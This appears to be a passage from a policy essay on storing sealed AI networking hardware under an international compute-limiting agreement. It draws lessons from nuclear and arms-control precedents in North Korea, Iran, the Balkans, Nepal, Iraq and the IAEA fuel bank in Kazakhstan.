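Harack and colleagues propose a data centre run by a neutral country or an international institution and inspected by both sides. Its main purpose is to let one state prove to the other that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. While a state trains a model, equipment in its own data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the state to specific data without revealing them. The state later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where computers check that the data match the commitments and run tests approved by both sides. Both sides learn the results, and the data centre then deletes the data.

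If one of the two rival states hosted the data centre, it could monitor the signals coming out, and the other would have more reason to fear for its secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore think a neutral state would probably be one of the best hosts. They also suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers on its own authority, in case an attacker tried to take the data. They argue that construction could start now, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

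A warehouse for switches would avoid most of those problems if inspectors had wiped the devices' settings and logs. But a right to destroy the contents would have a different effect there than in the neutral data centre, where a state that wipes a computer can still have the original data at home. A rival that could destroy stored switches at any time could keep the owner's cluster out of action when the owner needed it. The right would be more acceptable if it applied only after inspectors from both sides had detected a break-in, although the intruder might already have left with the equipment.

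Harack and colleagues also discuss ways of sharing the authority to issue the digital licences that chips could need in order to run. If five parties each hold a key and all five keys are needed, destroying one would stop all future licences. They therefore recommend considering rules that do not require unanimity. A store of sealed hardware might use such a rule by giving one vote each to the owner, its rival and three neutral states, and requiring three votes for a release. The rival could not block a release alone, and the owner would need the support of two neutral states if the rival objected. But a government that controls the site could ignore the vote and take the hardware by force. Chips could be made so that they do not work without the keys, but an ordinary switch would work for anyone who took it.

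Harack and colleagues suggest a version of national custody for armed forces that want to hide their computers. Both sides would inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, close it and fit it with tamper sensors. The owner could then move it to a secret location while the sensors continued to report. If contact were lost for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring the container in for reinspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because a rival might find the container by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reaction.

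The same monitoring could protect networking gear in an owner's depot, and would be simpler because sealed switches need no outside connection except for the alarm. The rival would learn at once that something had happened. But the monitoring would not slow the owner down, and if the depot were hidden, the rival could not interfere with the removal.

In a variation on this proposal, states that see AI development as the main threat would keep development in large data centres at known locations and put only inference in hidden containers. A state that began leaving the agreement would then risk its means of developing new AI, but not the AI systems its armed forces were already using. Harack and colleagues think this would reduce the temptation to strike first. Sealed storage would similarly divide the functions of a training cluster.

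### Secret projects and better algorithms

Custody works only on hardware that the parties know about. This limit came up in the discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The group recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that delay, it would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. The announcement leaves the treatment of hardware to the scenario itself, but readers argued in the comments about whether such an agreement could last.

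One reader argued that controlling giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The reader wanted to keep advanced research secret and to station Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and vice versa. Another pointed out that both governments would then know any such algorithm and could "secretly defect" by running it in covert projects. The first reader did not explain how the agreement could remain stable, but replied that this would still be better than publication, although human extinction would probably follow within three years anyway.

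One of the plan's authors was open to stricter limits on research if governments would adopt them, but warned that restricting speech could make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Other readers thought the objection was overstated. One noted that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and another noted that most of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

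The dispute matters for sealed storage because better algorithms reduce the networking gear a cheat needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the two-week training run on 2,048 H100s in the earlier example would need only about 76, one twenty-seventh as many. That is roughly one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would probably keep its internal links, so the run would no longer need the stored gear. Scher and colleagues would ban most research into better algorithms, and a storage scheme would depend on that ban or on a ceiling that fell every year.

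A covert project would also need chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If even 10,000 of these were in an undeclared cluster with newly bought switches, its owner could train models without taking hardware from the store.

The growth of legal computing power would also matter. One reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of computing hardware to one in which countries build many new data centres. Sealed hardware would stay useful for longer under those restrictions. If countries kept building, they would have to deposit more hardware each time they built a new training cluster.

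### The missing rules for networking gear

The arrangements in the two proposals differ most in where the hardware would be and who could release it.

| Arrangement | Owner | Location | Release authority | Response to seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitored clusters | Companies and states, as now | Owner's soil | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Sanctions or other pressure, then sabotage, seizure or attack |
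| Scher and colleagues: clusters of a departing state | Not specified | Outside that state, unless destroyed | Executive Council | The same measures |
| Harack and colleagues: neutral data centre | Not specified; states could place their own computers there | Preferably a neutral state | Both sides together | Each side might reserve a right to wipe or destroy the computers |
| Harack and colleagues: sealed containers | Owner state | Secret, chosen by the owner | Owner can move them; both sides reinspect | Sensors reveal tampering or loss of contact |

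Scher and colleagues come closest to a rule for networking gear by allowing the technical body to limit the bandwidth between chips. One way to do this is to fit slower cables, but Scher and colleagues do not specify what would happen to the fast cables and switches. If an owner kept them in the next room, retrieval would take little more than the time needed to reconnect and test the cluster.

The draft treaty's definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, and the register must list the links between chips. But the rules on notice, approval and supervised destruction apply only to AI chips, so an owner could take 5,000 switches out of a declared site without giving notice. After a violation, the Council could order a state to give up AI hardware, including its switches, but the draft does not identify who would receive them.

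A storage agreement could extend the 14-day notice and the supervised destruction to every networking part in the register. It would also need to control new networking equipment. The Council may limit the yearly production of AI chips so that no state builds up a stockpile for use after withdrawal, but a similar limit on switches would also affect ordinary data centres. Negotiators could instead require manufacturers to report large orders and let inspectors compare those orders with the networks each buyer had declared.

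## The record of national custody under outside seals

North Korea and Iran have kept nuclear material and equipment at home under outside seals. Iraq has done the same with explosives, and the parties to wars in Croatia, Bosnia and Nepal have kept weapons under outside guard or monitoring. In these cases, the seals usually alerted other states when the owner removed something, but did little to slow the owner down.

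### Spent fuel at Yongbyon

In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) estimates that the rods held 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that year, North Korea shut down the reactor, stopped building two larger ones and closed the plant that could separate the plutonium. In return it was to receive, among other things, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

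The fuel rods at Yongbyon corroded in a pool for more than two years before American contractors packed them into 400 steel canisters. Each canister held about 20 rods under a lid with about 20 bolts. Preparations began in 1995 and the packing ended in June 2000, according to Hecker's 2004 testimony to the US Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*. The IAEA put seals on the underwater racks, but North Korea kept control of the site. Cameras watched the pool around the clock and two inspectors lived at the site, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

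The arrangement broke down over a suspected programme elsewhere. In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret project to enrich uranium. Fuel oil deliveries stopped, and North Korean officials later told Hecker that American actions that November had made them abandon the deal. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the dates of what followed.

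- **12 December:** North Korea announces that it will restart its facilities and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA urges it to leave them in place and proposes a meeting of experts.
- **21 December:** North Korea cuts most of the seals at the reactor.
- **22 December:** It cuts all the seals at the pool and disables the cameras.
- **23 and 24 December:** It removes seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant.
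- **27 December:** It tells the inspectors to leave. The last two go on 31 December.

The seals at Yongbyon could not reveal or prevent enrichment at an undeclared site. Seals on stored networking gear would not reveal a secret cluster either.

North Korea also disputed the IAEA's authority, arguing on 14 December that the freeze rested on its deal with the United States and did not concern the agency. The IAEA replied that a separate safeguards agreement still applied, but that it needed time to work out which seals could be removed. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by giving the inspecting body rights of its own and listing in advance which seals must stay in place if the main agreement fails.

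Detection worked well at first. According to the IAEA, inspectors watched North Korean staff cut the seals and turn the cameras to the wall, and they saved the recordings from 15 cameras. But outsiders knew much less after the inspectors left. In January 2003, journalists reported that American satellites had detected trucks at the site. The trucks could have been carrying spent fuel to the reprocessing plant, fresh fuel to the reactor, or both.

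How quickly North Korea obtained the plutonium is still uncertain. Wolfsthal, writing that month, estimated that North Korea could safely empty 8 to 10 canisters a day if all four work stations were running, and finish in 40 to 50 days. With the stations in poor repair, the work might take 160 to 200 days. The reprocessing plant was only about a quarter of a mile away.

North Korean officials told Hecker that they had reprocessed all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. They put the plant's capacity at 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate the 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days, which fits into the five and a half months they claimed. But in April 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), officials had announced that the work was already complete. At the stated rate, the plant could have processed at most about 39 tonnes by the end of April, so either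 the April claim or the later account was false.

Hecker visited in January 2004 and found the pool empty. Some canisters were still closed, so he picked one at random, and it contained no rods. He could not confirm that the plant had run in the first half of 2003. His hosts showed him what they described as 200 grams of plutonium metal, but Arms Control Today reported that it might have come from an earlier batch. Hecker suspected that they had invited his group because Washington doubted their claims. A government that has broken an agreement may want its rivals to overestimate its progress, which they can't easily check without inspectors.

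If the claimed starting date is right, the first rods entered the plant just over three weeks after the seals at the pool came off, and the last about six months after. Opening canisters and chemical processing took up nearly all of that time. The officials also said they had needed three months to install the equipment for turning the product into metal. Networking gear needs no such processing, so storing it a quarter of a mile from the cluster would cause much less delay.

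Other governments protested but did not stop the work. The IAEA's Board condemned North Korea on 6 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The United States called on North Korea to scrap its weapons programme and refused to be threatened into negotiating, The Independent reported. By Wolfsthal's estimate, the canisters would take one to six months to empty, so other governments had a useful warning. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the reactor in February.

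Resealing the rods would not have restored the inspectors' earlier knowledge of them. During the packing, North Korea had let inspectors weigh the rods and take simple radiation readings, but it had refused the detailed measurements that would have let them identify each rod later. Even if inspectors found every canister closed, Wolfsthal expected the checks to take months or years without reaching full certainty. With switches, inspectors could record each device's serial number, photograph it and copy its software before sealing it.

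The frozen equipment also deteriorated. North Korean officials said that one of the unfinished reactors had been within a year of completion in 1994. Ten years later Hecker saw cracked concrete and corroded steel there, and he judged that finishing it would take much more than a year. His hosts told him that about half of the canisters had leaked. Switches in a dry warehouse would fare better, but an honest owner would still want the right to inspect and test them.

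### Iran's centrifuges in the next hall

Iran's case is closer to sealed networking gear, because Iran stored equipment rather than material. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. One machine achieves little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, which depends on its connections just as a training cluster does.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and agreed not to enrich above 3.67% for 15 years. For ten years it could run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its main plant at Natanz. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich uranium.

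Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. About 2,000 came from Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The nuclear deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to store them in Hall B of the underground plant at Natanz. The centrifuges still in service were in Hall A of the same plant, so Iran stored most of its enrichment capacity next to the hall where it would use it.

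The annex required Iran to store pipes, valves, pressure sensors and the devices that control the motors' speed in Hall B along with the centrifuges. At Fordow, Iran also had to remove vacuum pumps, control cabinets, electrical cables and, in one wing, even the blocks on which the machines stood. Anyone restoring a cascade would have to rebuild this infrastructure first. An AI agreement could copy this by storing cable trays, power supplies for the switches and configuration files along with the switches, which would make retrieval take longer at little cost.

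For a few items, the deal went beyond storage and required permanent damage. Iran had to inject epoxy resin into the pipes of one test cascade and take out its rotors. It also had to remove the core vessel of an unfinished reactor and fill the vessel's openings with concrete, which left it beyond repair. The parties chose storage for most of the equipment so that Iran, which expected the limits to expire, could bring it back into use.

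The rules for taking machines out were strict and fairly simple:

- Iran could withdraw an IR-1 only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same type, one for one.
- The IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed the broken machine.
- Iran could not make new IR-1s until the stock had fallen to 500, and then only as fast as machines were failing.
- The newer IR-2m machines in storage had no permitted use.

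This is the one-for-one exchange suggested earlier for broken switches, plus a limit on production. The limit matters because a state with a growing supply of new machines has little need for old ones. Inspectors also tracked rotor tubes and bellows, two parts that Iran needed for every new centrifuge. But the *Implementation Day Report* by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, pointed out that the IAEA had no way to establish whether Iran had declared all its tubes and bellows.

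In the four weeks after 18 October 2015, Iran removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges from Hall A, or 147 a day, according to an analysis by the same institute, reported in World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It removed the more advanced IR-2ms more slowly, at six a day. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, and that February the IAEA confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that every stored machine remained in storage. Some seals were electronic and reported their status to inspectors. The agency expected all its additional work in Iran under the deal to cost €9.2 million a year, about 2% of the price of the $440 million network described earlier.

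Analysts disagreed about how much warning the arrangement would give. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time at 7 to 13 months, with the low figure based on Iran reinstalling its stored IR-2m centrifuges. The institute objected to claims of more than 12 months because nobody had explained why Iran would leave those machines in storage. A few advanced machines could thus change the estimate considerably. For the same reason, the fastest switches in a store of networking gear would deserve the most attention.

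In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions. Iran did not empty Hall B in response. A chronology by Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 核物質管理センター (2021), records a September 2019 letter in which Iran notified the IAEA that it would refit two test lines to hold 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s, another advanced type. The two cascades that the annex had sent into storage were exactly those sizes, so Iran probably took the machines from Hall B, although the matching numbers don't prove it.

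In 2020 Iran began moving three cascades of advanced machines from the above-ground test plant at Natanz to the underground plant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran enriching uranium with new machine at underground plant* (2021). The nuclear deal allowed only IR-1 machines in the underground plant. That December Iran announced three further IR-2m cascades. It began feeding uranium into the first of these, which had 174 machines, on 30 January 2021, according to an IAEA document cited in Israel Hayom's *Bucking against nuclear deal, Iran begins accelerated enrichment at Natanz* (2021). By 21 April the underground plant had six IR-2m cascades with up to 1,044 machines, according to Murphy's *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (2021).

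Going from one cascade to six meant installing about 870 machines in less than five months, or at least six a day. Iran had removed IR-2ms at close to that rate in 2015. It could probably have worked faster, since it announced each step and was using the steps to put pressure on the other parties. It is unclear how many of the 870 came from storage and how many were new. Still, the figures show that a state can bring back hundreds of delicate machines within months.

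Inspectors gradually came to know less about Iran's nuclear program, though no one cut a seal in front of them. Iran stopped the nuclear deal's special monitoring in February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement that expired in June, the IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran would hand over the recordings only later. By September inspectors could not service the equipment or replace its storage media, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021). The agency's head warned that this seriously compromised its ability to keep track of the program. A treaty could treat refusing to let inspectors change a camera's memory card the same as breaking a seal.

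An explosion and power cut at Natanz damaged an unknown number of centrifuges in April 2021. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2021* (2021) found that the number of working cascades had almost recovered by November. Thousands of spare IR-1 centrifuges were available in Hall B. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, neither normal failures nor the sabotage had substantially reduced Iran's total. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage against a state that tried to build superintelligence, and a nearby store of spare switches would likewise help that state repair the damage.

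By August 2024 Iran had about 16,900 centrifuges installed, nearly 10,600 of them advanced, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). The other 6,300 or so were IR-1s, only slightly more than the 6,104 that the deal had let Iran keep in place. Most of the stored machines had therefore not been reinstalled, except to replace lost ones. Nearly all the stored machines were IR-1s, so Iran must have built most of the advanced machines after 2015. It rebuilt its programme mainly with better equipment that had never been in storage. Networking gear improves faster than centrifuges, so an owner that could buy new switches would have even less reason to go back to its old ones.

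Iran's government could reasonably say that the other side had broken the agreement first. National custody served it well, because it could use its machines again without anyone's consent. But a government that had planned to cheat from the start could have done the same. Other states imposed sanctions and negotiated for years, until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

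### Heavy weapons near a front line

In Croatia and Bosnia, the weapons stores had foreign guards but stood on land controlled by the owners' forces. The Security Council authorised the full deployment of UNPROFOR, a peacekeeping force, on 7 April 1992, according to the UN Department of Public Information. In the parts of Croatia held by Serb militias, the Serbs placed heavy weapons in stores under UN control.

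In January 1993 Croatian troops crossed the truce line, and the Serbs took their weapons back from the UN depots to repel them (*Serbs seize weapons back as Croats attack*, The Independent). The UN demanded in *Security Council resolution 802 (1993)* that the Croats withdraw and the Serbs return the weapons. Neither side wanted to go first. By February, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1993), the Croatian president would withdraw his troops from the captured land only if the Serbs returned the weapons and disbanded their militias.

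The Serbs broke the seals because their rival had attacked in violation of the truce. The UN guards had not stopped the attack, and the Serbs did not wait for a ruling on who had broken the agreement. If the weapons had been in another country, the Serbs would have had to fight without them, so they would probably never have agreed to store them there. The owner of a training cluster has more time to respond, because a rival's secret training run takes weeks or months to give the rival an advantage. The owner might therefore wait for a ruling due within days, but is unlikely to wait for one with no deadline.

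In Bosnia, the UN banned heavy weapons around Sarajevo, and its troops guarded the sites where the weapons were collected. At 3.50 a.m. on 5 August 1994, Bosnian Serb forces took a tank and three armoured vehicles from a site at Ilidza that Ukrainian peacekeepers were guarding. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that the UN's chief of staff in Bosnia had demanded the weapons back by 7.15 a.m., and that a spokesman raised the possibility of air strikes. NATO aircraft attacked a Serb armoured vehicle later that day, and the Serbs returned what they had taken.

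Outsiders could respond within hours because they had announced the ban in advance, had aircraft nearby and faced a small target. The threat had stopped working by May 1995, when the Bosnian Serbs ignored a demand to return heavy weapons. NATO bombed their ammunition depots, and they took several hundred UN personnel hostage. Foreign guards at a store can deter a seizure if their governments are willing to fight for them, but the host can also threaten the guards. Inspectors at a data centre in a hostile state would be in a similar position.

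Owners did not always need force to take back their weapons. On 23 March of 1994 or 1995, Serb irregulars in eastern Croatia took 20 tanks, five cannons and three armoured vehicles from UN stores. A UN spokesman quoted by Hina said they needed the weapons for a three-day exercise and would return them. A state might similarly borrow its switches for a test and run a short training job before returning them. Such an exercise would need little time, since the 2,048 accelerators in the example reach the proposed ceiling in two weeks.

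### Containers in Nepal

Nepal's arrangement held, although the outsiders had less power there than in Bosnia. A ten-year civil war between the government and Maoist rebels ended in 2006. Under the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (Peace Agreements Database), the Maoist army moved into camps and put its weapons into containers, which its own units guarded. The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist commander of the camp kept the key, according to a UN mission text republished by RAOnline. IRIN (2006) reported that a camera filmed each storage site day and night while UN staff watched from an office in the camp.

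The Maoists stored 2,855 weapons. They kept 524 to guard the camps and 96 more until the parties could agree on security for their leaders, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. The Nepal Army then put 2,855 weapons of similar types into containers at a barracks in Kathmandu and kept its own key. It finished on 12 April 2007, according to The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* (2007).

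Storing equal numbers of weapons had symbolic value, but it restricted the Maoists more than the army, which was much larger and kept most of its weapons. Even the Maoists stored only 82% of the weapons they had declared. The arrangement was enough to build trust between parties that both wanted elections. A compute cap would need a much larger share under seal, more than 98% of the switches in the earlier example.

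There were some violations. In March 2007 the UN asked the Maoists about reports that they were keeping weapons outside the camps (UN News, *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms*). In April 2010 it condemned a Maoist commander for carrying arms in breach of the agreement. But neither army emptied its containers to resume the war. The UN mission ended in January 2011, after the parties reached a last-minute agreement on how monitoring would continue (UN News, *Nepal*, 2011).

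The UN could not have stopped a commander from opening a container, which would have taken only a minute. In August 2009 the UN mission reminded journalists that it had no power to enforce the agreement or control the camps (UNMIN, 2009). The arrangement held mainly because the Maoists had entered politics and had more to gain from it than from fighting. Letting each side keep its own keys may also have helped, since neither had to fear that the UN would give its weapons to the other.

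Nepal's experience is therefore evidence for national custody when the owners want the agreement to last. It is weaker evidence for cases where one side sees a decisive advantage in breaking the agreement. Nearly 3,000 rifles, machine guns and mortars would not have won the war for either side, whereas the first state to train a much more capable AI model might expect a large and lasting lead.

### When the state disappears: Al Qaqaa

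The outside seals on Iraqi explosives failed, although nobody has shown that the owner broke them. Al Qaqaa, a military complex south of Baghdad, stored about 195 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in a nuclear weapon. IAEA inspectors counted the explosives in January 2003 and put new seals on the bunkers. When they returned in March, they found the seals unbroken, so they did not look inside, according to HeraldNet's *Explosives feared in insurgent hands*. They left Iraq just before the American-led invasion.

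In October 2004, about 18 months after the government that guarded the bunkers collapsed, Iraq's new authorities officially notified the IAEA that the HMX was gone. In a letter that ElBaradei (2004), the agency's head, passed to the Security Council, they blamed theft and looting after 9 April 2003, the day Baghdad fell. *Explosives disappear from Iraqi facility*, in the Lawrence Journal-World, quoted Charles Duelfer, the head of a CIA-run group that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes, as saying that an American team had inspected the site in May 2003 and found no sign of explosives under UN seal.

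The Iraqi letter also listed 141 tonnes of a second explosive, RDX. Inspectors had monitored it but not sealed it, and most of it was at another site, as Albright and Hinderstein pointed out. They also mention a success at Al Qaqaa, where Iraq had moved a tonne of HMX to a nearby establishment but returned it on the IAEA's instructions before the January inspection.

The United States and China are unlikely to collapse as Iraq did, so looting is a small risk for hardware stored on their soil. The risk would be larger in an unstable host country. The inspectors at Al Qaqaa had left nobody behind who could check the seals. An alarm with its own power supply that sends its signal abroad would at least report a break-in at once, though someone would have to be ready to send guards.

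### What the warning was worth

The cases differ most in what happened between the first warning and the owner's use of the stored items.

| Store | How outsiders learned | What delayed the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rods, North Korea | Inspectors saw the seals cut | Opening canisters, then months of chemical work |
| Centrifuges, Iran | Iran announced its steps; inspectors checked them until monitoring weakened | Mostly Iran's own caution, then installation |
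| Heavy weapons, Croatia and Bosnia | UN guards were present | Almost nothing |
| Explosives, Iraq | A letter after about 18 months | Nothing, once the guards had gone |

No owner in these cases had to break through a strong physical barrier. Delays came from the condition of the stored items or the owner's own political calculation. The designers of a storage scheme can influence the condition of the items. Besides storing the parts separately, they could erase the switches' software and let an outside party hold the only approved copy, though each measure would also slow down an honest owner.

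Short delays would matter more for AI than they did at Yongbyon. North Korea needed months to turn its rods into plutonium metal, and other governments had at least weeks to respond, which they spent on letters and a resolution. A reconnected cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the proposed ceiling within hours, so the other parties would probably need to agree on a response before any warning came. At Ilidza, the response came within a day because governments had agreed on it in advance.

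Most of the warnings came from people and cameras, and the seals showed what the owner had touched. Inspectors at Yongbyon could list each day which buildings had lost their seals. Without this record, a government could claim that it had only opened a store for repairs. So a seal is useful even if anyone can cut it in seconds, as long as inspectors stay close enough to see the damage.

### The bias towards famous failures

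North Korea, Iran, Bosnia and Al Qaqaa are famous because the arrangements there failed, so an estimate of the failure rate of seals based on such cases would be far too high. The IAEA routinely seals nuclear material in many countries, and newspapers have no reason to report that an inspector found a seal intact. Even in Iraq the record was mixed. The IAEA returned twice after the invasion to Tuwaitha, a nuclear site with material under ordinary safeguards, and found nothing missing that would help to make a weapon, according to Arms Control Today.

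The record could also make national custody look safer than it is. Most sealed material belongs to governments that have no wish to misuse it, so its safety is little evidence of what an owner would do under strong temptation. A proper comparison would cover only stores whose owners badly wanted the contents back, and there are few of those. The record also omits undetected removals, which nobody can count.

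The best-known failures took years to occur. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. Iran kept its machines in storage for more than three and a half years before it prepared to rebuild the two test cascades, and for the last 16 months the United States was already outside the deal. In each case the political bargain had collapsed before the owner openly ended the freeze or storage. This suggests that national custody can last as long as the owner still values the agreement, which makes it better suited to a pause of a few years than to a halt meant to last decades.

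## The fuel bank in Kazakhstan: an international stock on a host state's soil

An owner that stores sealed hardware at home can take it back as soon as the agreement fails. An international store in another country would be harder for the owner to raid, and the IAEA runs one for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) in 60 steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. LEU contains less than 20% uranium-235. This stock contains at most 4.95%, which suits power reactors but is far too low for a bomb. According to the IAEA, the stock is enough for one full load of a large reactor or three partial refuellings.

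The bank is a form of insurance. If a supplier cut off a country's reactor fuel over a political quarrel, the country could buy from the bank, so it would have less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons.

### Nine years from approval to a full store

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank if others gave $100 million. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan formally offered a site in July 2011. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in August 2015, after almost three and a half years of talks. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, blamed the delay on both sides' inexperience and on the agency's demands. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* mentions 2013 reports that local opposition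 and the risk of earthquakes had ruled out the Ulba plant, but the negotiators later returned to it.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017, and the storage building opened that August. The French company Orano and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, won the contract to supply the uranium, which arrived in October and December 2019.

Governments could set up a warehouse for networking gear faster than the fuel bank, since they would not have to buy the contents or meet nuclear safety rules. But negotiating the bank took longer than building it, and a gear store would need similar negotiations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to bring their chips into declared sites. An international store could hardly open by then unless a host had agreed to the terms in advance, so the owners would probably have to hold their own gear at first.

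Donors gave about $150 million, which the IAEA expects to cover 20 years of operation. *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟*, a 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, puts the American share at $49.5 million, about a third. Russia and China are not among the donors. Their absence matters little for a fuel reserve, but China would have reason to distrust a custodian of its switches if the United States paid a third of the custodian's costs.

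### Who owns, guards and enters the store

Article IV of the host agreement, included in full in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2016), gives the IAEA legal ownership and control of the uranium. But the Ulba plant's staff handle and store the cylinders under contract, and Kazakh police or other guards protect the perimeter. The IAEA therefore holds title and the authority to release the uranium, while physical possession is Kazakh, which makes the bank more like third-country custody than its name suggests.

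Under the same article, nobody in Kazakhstan may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate IAEA property, whether through the government, the courts or the legislature. The definition covers assets the agency manages as well as those it owns, so similar wording could protect switches that still belonged to a company. If a cloud provider with 5,000 switches in the store went bankrupt, its creditors might ask a local court to hand over the switches, but the immunity would prevent the court from doing so. It would not stop a government that was willing to break the agreement.

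Kazakhs may enter the bank only with the Director General's consent, except in three situations:

- state regulators are inspecting the site for safety, security or safeguards;
- the operator is doing the work it has contracted to do;
- an emergency, or the threat of one, requires urgent action.

The operator must record each of these visits and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible. The published agreement lets plant staff enter without permission for routine work as well as in an emergency, although Rauf thought it allowed this only in an emergency. These exceptions do little harm when the contents weigh more than a tonne each. But a technician could put optical transceivers in a pocket, so a store of AI hardware would need a second lock that only the international body could open.

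IAEA staff have unhindered access at all times, although Kazakhstan may escort them. They may add their own locks and seals, and install equipment to detect illegal removal, sabotage or forcible seizure. Kazakhstan may not expel them or refuse them entry because of their official work. Such a clause depends heavily on the host's willingness to honor it, as North Korea showed when it expelled inspectors in 2002. Kazakhstan has less reason than North Korea did to break the clause, because it does not own the stock and has no rival to catch up with.

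The guards are there to keep out thieves and protesters. If the Director General asks for more police, Kazakhstan must supply enough to keep order. No clause provides for guards from other countries, so the IAEA has no protection against the guards' own government. It relies on Kazakhstan's lack of interest in the contents. The country is the world's largest uranium producer, and the bank's 90 tonnes are less than a tenth of what the Ulba plant once held as working stock, according to the Kazakh newspaper article *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026). The bank's quiet record since 2019 is therefore weak evidence of how a host would behave if it could gain from a seizure, for example by getting a large payment from the owner.

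Kazakhstan is the responsible state for a nuclear accident under an international liability convention. For other losses, each side is responsible for its own acts, and Kazakhstan is also responsible for the operator's. A store of sealed AI hardware could copy the second rule to cover staff who damaged or altered a switch. But compensation would not make up for the months a state lost if its equipment came back unusable.

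The stock's cylinders also have to pass regular tests. Until recently, the standard method was to take each one away, empty it, test it with water and refill it. Вологодская reports that Austrian and Bulgarian specialists checked 24 cylinders by ultrasound in 2023 without emptying them, and that the other 36 passed the same test in 2024. Inspectors could likewise test switches inside the store, so that no device had to leave.

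### Disputes and the end of the lease

If Kazakhstan refused to let a shipment leave and talks failed, the dispute would go to three arbitrators. The IAEA could choose its arbitrator at once, but Kazakhstan could take six months to choose its own. If it still hadn't chosen by then, the IAEA could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose for Kazakhstan. The two arbitrators would then have six months to agree on a third. A year could pass before the tribunal was complete, and the agreement sets no deadline for the ruling.

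Such a wait would probably be too long for a state that needed its networking gear back because a rival had cheated, though a power company with fuel in its reactor might survive it. In Gan's example, cooperation fails if retrieval takes more than about five months. An agreement on sealed gear would need arbitrators in office from the first day and a deadline of days or weeks for urgent rulings.

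The host agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side objects at least a year before it expires. The first term runs until the end of January 2027, so the deadline for objecting to renewal passed in January 2026. The two sides can also agree to end it, and either can end it with a year's notice if the other has seriously violated it. Kazakhstan therefore cannot lawfully evict the bank at short notice.

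If the bank had to leave Kazakhstan, the IAEA would pay for the move unless a Kazakh violation had caused it. The two sides would have to cooperate to close the bank as soon as possible, but their agreement names no new site and sets no deadline for removing the uranium. If the IAEA found no new host, it could probably sell the uranium, since it is standard reactor fuel. The custodian of sealed switches could not sell them without undermining the compute cap, and returning them would end the cap. An agreement on sealed hardware should therefore name a second host before the first shipment arrives.

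The agreement covers only low-enriched uranium. Specialists cited by Al Bayan warn that the bank could not legally take highly enriched uranium, so Kazakhstan's 2026 offer to accept Iran's stock would need a separate legal framework, new facilities and new funding. Similarly, a host that already stores uranium for the IAEA would need a new agreement before it could store switches.

### The railway through Russia or China

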